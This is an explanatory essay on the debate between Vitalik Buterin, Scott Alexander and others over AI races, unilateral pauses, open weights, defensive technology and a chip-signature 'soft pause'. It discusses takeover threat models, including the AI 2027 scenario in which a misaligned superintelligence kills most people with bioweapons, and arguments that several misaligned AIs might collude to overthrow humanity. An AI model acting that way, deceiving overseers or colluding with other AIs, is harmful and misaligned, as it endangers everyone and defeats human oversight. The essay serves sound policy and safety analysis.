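If A and B want only a safe outcome, inspections could solve this, because each would prefer a shared pause to winning and would need only proof that the other had stopped. Inspections won't be enough if each also fears what the other would do with the power, because A might then keep going even when it knew B had stopped. In his reply, which Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but not that this is a reason for one of them to give up.

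### Open weights and a divided model

Buterin's distrust of the leading companies makes him more sympathetic to those trying to catch up. American critics sometimes call Chinese laboratories "distillation attackers", meaning that they train their models on the outputs of other companies' models without permission. Buterin finds it hard to take the insult seriously. He says he sympathizes with open-weights laboratories in China and elsewhere, and EconoTimes reports that he doesn't want people to judge them all under one label.

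Part of his reason is who gets the benefits. According to EconoTimes, he thinks the leading laboratories' plans for sharing wealth focus on their own countries and include nothing enforceable for the rest of the world. A person in Nigeria or Indonesia would have no legal claim on an American company's profits, but could run a published model. Open models could also give more people defensive tools and leave fewer countries dependent on a handful of firms.

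A supporter of Plan C would see this as close to sabotage, because anything that helps the followers catch up leaves less time for alignment, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. If open models shortened a six-month lead to two months, the careful companies would lose four months of the alignment work the plan depends on. Buterin can answer that he doesn't trust them to use the time well, but then he needs another way to make the most dangerous systems safe.

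In the last part of his essay, Buterin considers how he would approach AI safety if he worried more about superintelligence and open weights but kept the ethics he learned from Alexander. According to EconoTimes, he has proposed a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, making it harder for one organization to control them all.

A simple version might put a third of the model's weights in each of three countries. The model would work only if all three took part, so any one country could switch it off and none could use it alone. That makes it an attractive answer to Buterin's fear of a single controller.

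The arrangement has some obvious difficulties. Whoever trained the model would have the complete weights at the start, unless the training was split as well. The sites would have to exchange data constantly while the model ran, which would be slow over long distances. The three governments could also work together against everyone else. The arrangement would control only the model inside it, so it would still need something like Plan A to stop others from building another elsewhere.

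### Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the second militia

Alexander replied to Buterin on X with several analogies, which Pace reproduces. He says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but wouldn't want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He hates Twitter but stays on it to avoid leaving the public square to bad people.

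In each case Alexander has already tried or endorsed an arrangement that would be better for everyone, and is asking what to do without it. Buterin's appeal to universal rules doesn't really address this, because a rule that would work well if everyone followed it can be disastrous for the only person who does.

Pace thinks the analogies leave out the danger of what the good side is building. He imagines Mexican drug cartels preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens who prepare to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another example, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and one country races to threaten this before another can. He also describes a company that switches from AI safety to building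 a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

Pace's examples fit the risk of an AI takeover better. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger Ukraine, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for deterrence without firing them. But a careful company that builds a superintelligence might lose control of it, and the superintelligence might kill everyone. However, Pace's militia example assumes a government strong enough to arrest both sides, and Alexander is asking what to do when there isn't one.

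Their disagreement depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is. If its AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and its rival's had a 50% chance, helping it win would look much like arming Ukraine. If the chances were 45% and 50%, helping it win would look more like joining the second doomsday company, and even a small chance of getting both to stop would be worth more than winning.

### Stopping first and seeing who follows

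Alexander describes a harsher version of SURA than the one Buterin defends. Buterin applies it to people inside a frontier company who already think the company is recklessly building something that could end the world. According to EconoTimes, he offers quitting and speaking out as one option, alongside work devoted entirely to social benefit or a quieter and more dignified exit. His version does not require workers to resign if they think their company is reducing the danger.

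In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of companies, arguing that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company starts training again.

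This removes much of the downside that worries Alexander. A company with a six-month lead that stopped for two months and then resumed would still be about four months ahead. It would have done two months of alignment work, kept selling its products and kept its safety-minded staff. A company only two months ahead would be risking its whole lead, so the same offer is much riskier when the race is close.

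Irving argues that asking companies to promise to stop if the others do would be no easier than asking one to pause alone, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do. A company that pauses alone can start immediately and define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then invite other companies and governments to help strengthen the definition. This also avoids the problem of everyone waiting for somebody else to go first.

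The ambiguity returns when the company must decide whether to resume. A rival might cancel one training run but continue another, or say it has stopped without letting anyone check. Managers losing ground every week would be tempted to conclude that the pause had failed. They could guard against this by announcing at the start how long the pause would last and what rivals would have to do for it to continue, and by letting outsiders judge whether the rivals had done it.

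## Whether many rival AI powers could prevent an AI takeover

Buterin fears both a human takeover and an AI takeover, and how widely advanced AI is distributed affects the two risks in opposite ways. Spreading it among many owners makes a human takeover harder, but it also means that more owners have to be careful to prevent an AI takeover. Buterin can avoid this trade-off only if having many rival AI powers is itself good protection against a rogue AI. That requires the rivals to stay roughly equal in power, or the weaker ones to be able to defend themselves against the strongest.

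### How leads grow

Whether rivals keep pace with each other depends on how AI improves. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as a new algorithm or a breakthrough in nanotechnology. Whoever made it could find all the other improvements before anyone else, and then take over.

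Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every six months and a follower is always six months behind. The leader will then be exactly twice as capable for as long as the race lasts. Now suppose that after t years the leader's capability is 1/(3 − t) and the follower's is 1/(3.5 − t). The follower is still always six months behind, but growth keeps speeding up:

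| Years into the race | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2.9 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6 |

No real technology could follow this curve to the end, because it reaches infinity after three years. But it shows how a lag that hardly matters at first could become decisive even if it never gets longer. The gap would widen more abruptly if the leader in the exponential race found a way to multiply its capability by 100. The ratio of its capability to the follower's would then jump from 2 to 200 until the follower found it too.

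With these numbers, a follower that can hold off an attacker ten times as capable as itself is safe forever in the exponential race, but for only about 2.94 years in the accelerating one. If it could hold off only an attacker twice as capable, it would be safe for 2.5 years in the accelerating race, so a fivefold improvement in defence adds a little over five months. Defence can therefore make a multipolar world stable if growth is exponential, but if growth keeps accelerating, it only delays the point at which the leader can overpower the follower.

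Buterin already doubted in 2023 that a world of many AIs would be stable, largely because of his experience with Ethereum. Its community tries to stop any one program from running more than half of the network, to limit the largest pools of participants and to spread the computers over more countries. He describes these efforts as the old libertarian dream of a market in which social pressure replaces the antitrust regulator. They have partly worked, and the share of the network running Prysm, one of these programs, has fallen, but only because people kept working at it. He added that many ordinary markets are natural monopolies, and that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no force can restore the balance.

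Ethereum was also an easy case because Prysm's users could switch to another free program and nearly everyone involved wanted the network to stay decentralized. The owner of the leading AI, however, would have strong reason to keep its lead, and an AI acting on its own might not respond to social pressure.

### Mountains and steppes

D/acc is meant to make it matter less who is ahead. Buterin takes his model from geography. His examples include Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, people used the terrain to stay out of reach of states. He also borrows a contrast between maritime and continental powers from the historian Sarah Paine. An island power is hard to invade and lives by trade, so it can be open and free. On the Mongolian steppes, people had to conquer or be conquered, which encouraged the kind of government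 that nobody wants to live under. Buterin's ideal is a place that is easy to trade with and hard to invade, and he wants technology to make the whole world more like that.

Buterin doesn't think this is mainly about weapons. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so he would like homes and villages to be able to produce their own electricity, food and perhaps vaccines.

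In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that AI might favour defence in contests between machines but attack in contests between machines and people. Programmers can fix a software flaw almost as soon as they find it, but nobody can rewrite the human body when an AI discovers a new way to make it ill. Buterin proposed putting machines between people and the threat. For example, some cryptocurrency wallets already simulate a payment and show users what it would do before they approve it. Air purifiers similarly protect the body, and Wiblin conceded that they weakened his objection.

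### The reply to AI 2027

Buterin tested these ideas against *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an American company racing against China builds a misaligned superintelligence, and a system called Consensus-1 eventually controls the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

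Buterin mostly accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

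Buterin gives rough numbers for defending against a biological attack. Cleaner air might cut the spread of disease by a factor of four. If people learned immediately that they were infected and stayed at home, the spread might fall by another factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these estimates imply an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles can infect about 18 others in a population without immunity, so after such a reduction each case would cause about one more, and the outbreak would stop growing.

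That leaves very little margin, though Buterin thinks better technology could do more. The weapon in *AI 2027* is also designed to spread unnoticed. If the tests missed it, the factor of three would disappear, and each person could still infect three others. Buterin is counting on devices that detect new viruses by sequencing whatever is in the environment.

He admits that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with all of this, but he thinks defenders don't need a clean victory. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. This is a sensible point about an AI that has to act soon, but one that can wait might keep improving its odds.

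The biological defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control the local authorities that run them, can't hack them all at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin thinks Consensus-1 might or might not control the local authorities, depending on whether governments all buy their security from one supplier.

Buterin accepts that a hacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find lots of bugs. But if everybody had one, he argues, developers would run it on their code before releasing it, and the hacker would find nothing. As evidence that software is heading this way, he cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because he got the figures from an AI research tool. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts. His better argument is that if 100 million copies of a superintelligence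 can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants their own devices to run AI that is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". Universal adoption would take too long if a takeover were only a few years away, but he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have such tools.

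Buterin infers from this that the world may not need a benevolent dominant power, and that trying to create one could make people less safe, because nobody else could resist the dominant AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore thinks hostility to open-source AI and the urge to beat China both become more dangerous, although he doesn't think publishing a model makes it good to advance the frontier. He calls both his own arguments and the scenario he is responding to speculative.

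### Why rivals might not help

The commenter abramdemski objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans could think of. Showing that three methods might fail doesn't show that every method would. No list of defences could fully answer this objection, so it is hard to rebut but also hard to use. Secure computers and independent local authorities would at least obstruct many plans nobody has thought of, because most plans need control of machines or people.

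His other, stronger objection is that the best AIs in *AI 2027* are all on the same side, and people would be relying on them to design the defences. The AIs could fail to deliver the important ones or deliver poor versions. abramdemski adds that even if there were hundreds of leading companies, their AIs might share the same faults because the companies would use similar methods and data.

Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly rival AI could defeat any particular attack if it prepared in time, but he doubted that there would be such a rival. He expected companies to merge or drive each other out of business, and he thought a six-month lead would probably be too big for a friendly AI to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI. He expected the extra work of alignment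 to set a careful company back by more than three months. In June 2026, Ajeya Cotra observed that three leading companies were within a few months of each other. This meets part of Kokotajlo's condition, but it doesn't show whether the companies' AIs are aligned.

Tom Davidson replied that six months is a short time when building physical infrastructure takes years. Both could be right about different kinds of attack. An AI that needs factories and robots can't follow the steepest part of the curve in the table, because those take time to build. An AI that only needs to persuade or hack people might be able to, and a follower six months behind could then be six times weaker.

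Resisting cyberattacks may also not be enough. Kokotajlo pointed out that even if France's power grid withstood superintelligent hackers, France would still have to beat an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains if there were no aligned one. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make a deal with humans instead. He suggested that one AI could expose the others in exchange for a reward, and that courts and laws make human promises easier to believe. Another commenter, GideonF, imagined an AI that helped humanity defeat two others and got 80% of all future resources, instead of the third it would get from a three-way split.

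Finnveden thought people would probably not make such an offer even if it would save them. Thane Ruthenis thought any deal would be worthless, because humans couldn't check whether a superintelligence was keeping it, and the AI could break it once humans were no longer useful. Davidson's argument works best for AIs not far above human ability, when people can still understand the evidence that one AI offers against another. At higher levels of ability, a balance of power between AIs could last a long time without giving humans any power.

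Open weights even out power between companies, but they help attackers as well as defenders. Yonathan Arbel noted that users were already removing the safety training from many published models, and that the next big advance might run on a small amount of rented computing power. One attacker with such a model could start an epidemic, while defending against it requires filters in millions of buildings. Buterin's case for open weights is therefore much stronger if the filters are installed first.

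Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that they would. People had already reported chatbots drawing users into psychosis, and he asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk those users out of it. He argued that the world doesn't invest properly in defences even after a disaster, and gave the response to COVID as an example. Buterin has made much the same complaint about COVID, which makes Yudkowsky's objection hard for him to dismiss.

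More rivals also make it harder for everyone to stop. When he set out the case for centralized AI in 2024, Buterin described five countries and giant companies that keep going faster because each thinks winning the race would let it take over the world. Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreed pause. The chance that all of them keep to it is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten.

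Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that building one dominant aligned AI shouldn't be the only path. But he rejected Buterin's preference for technologies that "armor the sheep" over those that "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He wants international regulation of advanced AI, which he compares to the UN Security Council.

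### The soft pause

Buterin had proposed something similar six months earlier. In *Vitalik's new article*, a translation of *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) responded to critics who said that d/acc would be fine with fifty years to prepare, but not with five. His first choice was to make people legally liable for harm done with AI, starting with users. He also suggested liability for the owners of devices that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure those devices. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would support a soft pause.

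The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks one year of work in a wartime spirit could be worth a hundred years of complacency. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Manufacturers put a secure module in every industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices such as laptops.
2. Each week, the module needs fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
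3. If all three sign, the chips keep running for another week.
4. If any of them refuses, the chips stop when the current authorization runs out.

A signature that kept one chip running would work on all the others, because it would not name a particular device. The three bodies therefore could not shut down China's data centres and leave America's running, or the other way round, and they could not quietly exempt an army. This matters a great deal to Buterin, because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments exempt their own militaries from ordinary safety laws. He prefers the signature scheme to the plan proposed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which America would win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

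The soft pause is a form of central control, and Buterin had earlier described the danger. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he worried that people would try to seize any system powerful enough to enforce a pause and use it for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. The proposal only partly addresses that worry. The three bodies would have no advanced AI of their own, but any one of them could threaten to switch off most of the world's AI unless it got what it wanted. That threat would become more powerful as hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI.

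Even so, a body that refused to sign would hurt its own members too, and governments could replace its leaders or the chips. The worst it could do by abusing its power is cause a damaging shutdown, and people could recover from that more easily than from permanent rule.

Cheating is a bigger problem. If someone secretly kept 1% of the world's computing power outside the system, they would control about half of what was still running after a 99% cut to everything else. The pause could then help create the single controller it was designed to avoid. Buterin would rely on random inspections to prevent this, and they would have to be very good.

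The bodies would also have to act before a superintelligence existed, when the evidence of danger would be weaker and stopping would look harder to justify. Switching off chips later wouldn't delete the models that companies had already trained. If computing power that could run 100 million copies of a superintelligence fell by 99%, the rest could still run a million.

According to Coinlive, one critic called the plan naive because it would need military enforcement that was never going to happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said the same was true to some extent of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He also presents the plan as temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. People would therefore have to use the time to build their defences.

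### Four years or eight

Buterin again defended a slower pace in a debate with Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic and promotes e/acc as Beff Jezos. The debate came out on 25 March 2026, according to Metacast's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released it again in April. Coinlive reports that Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI) but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He also complained of an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" in America, where some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless.

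Verdon argues, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, that broad competition spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. This is plausible while knowledge leaks quickly and growth stays exponential, because followers can then keep up. The argument fails if growth accelerates so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive, because competition alone does not stop the leader from pulling away.

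Delay wouldn't stop the leader's advantage from growing either. If the accelerating curve ended in eight years instead of four, a follower six months behind would still face a ratio of 1.5 with one year left and 6 with about a month left. The extra four years would help only if people used them to install filters, secure their computers and agree on how to stop.
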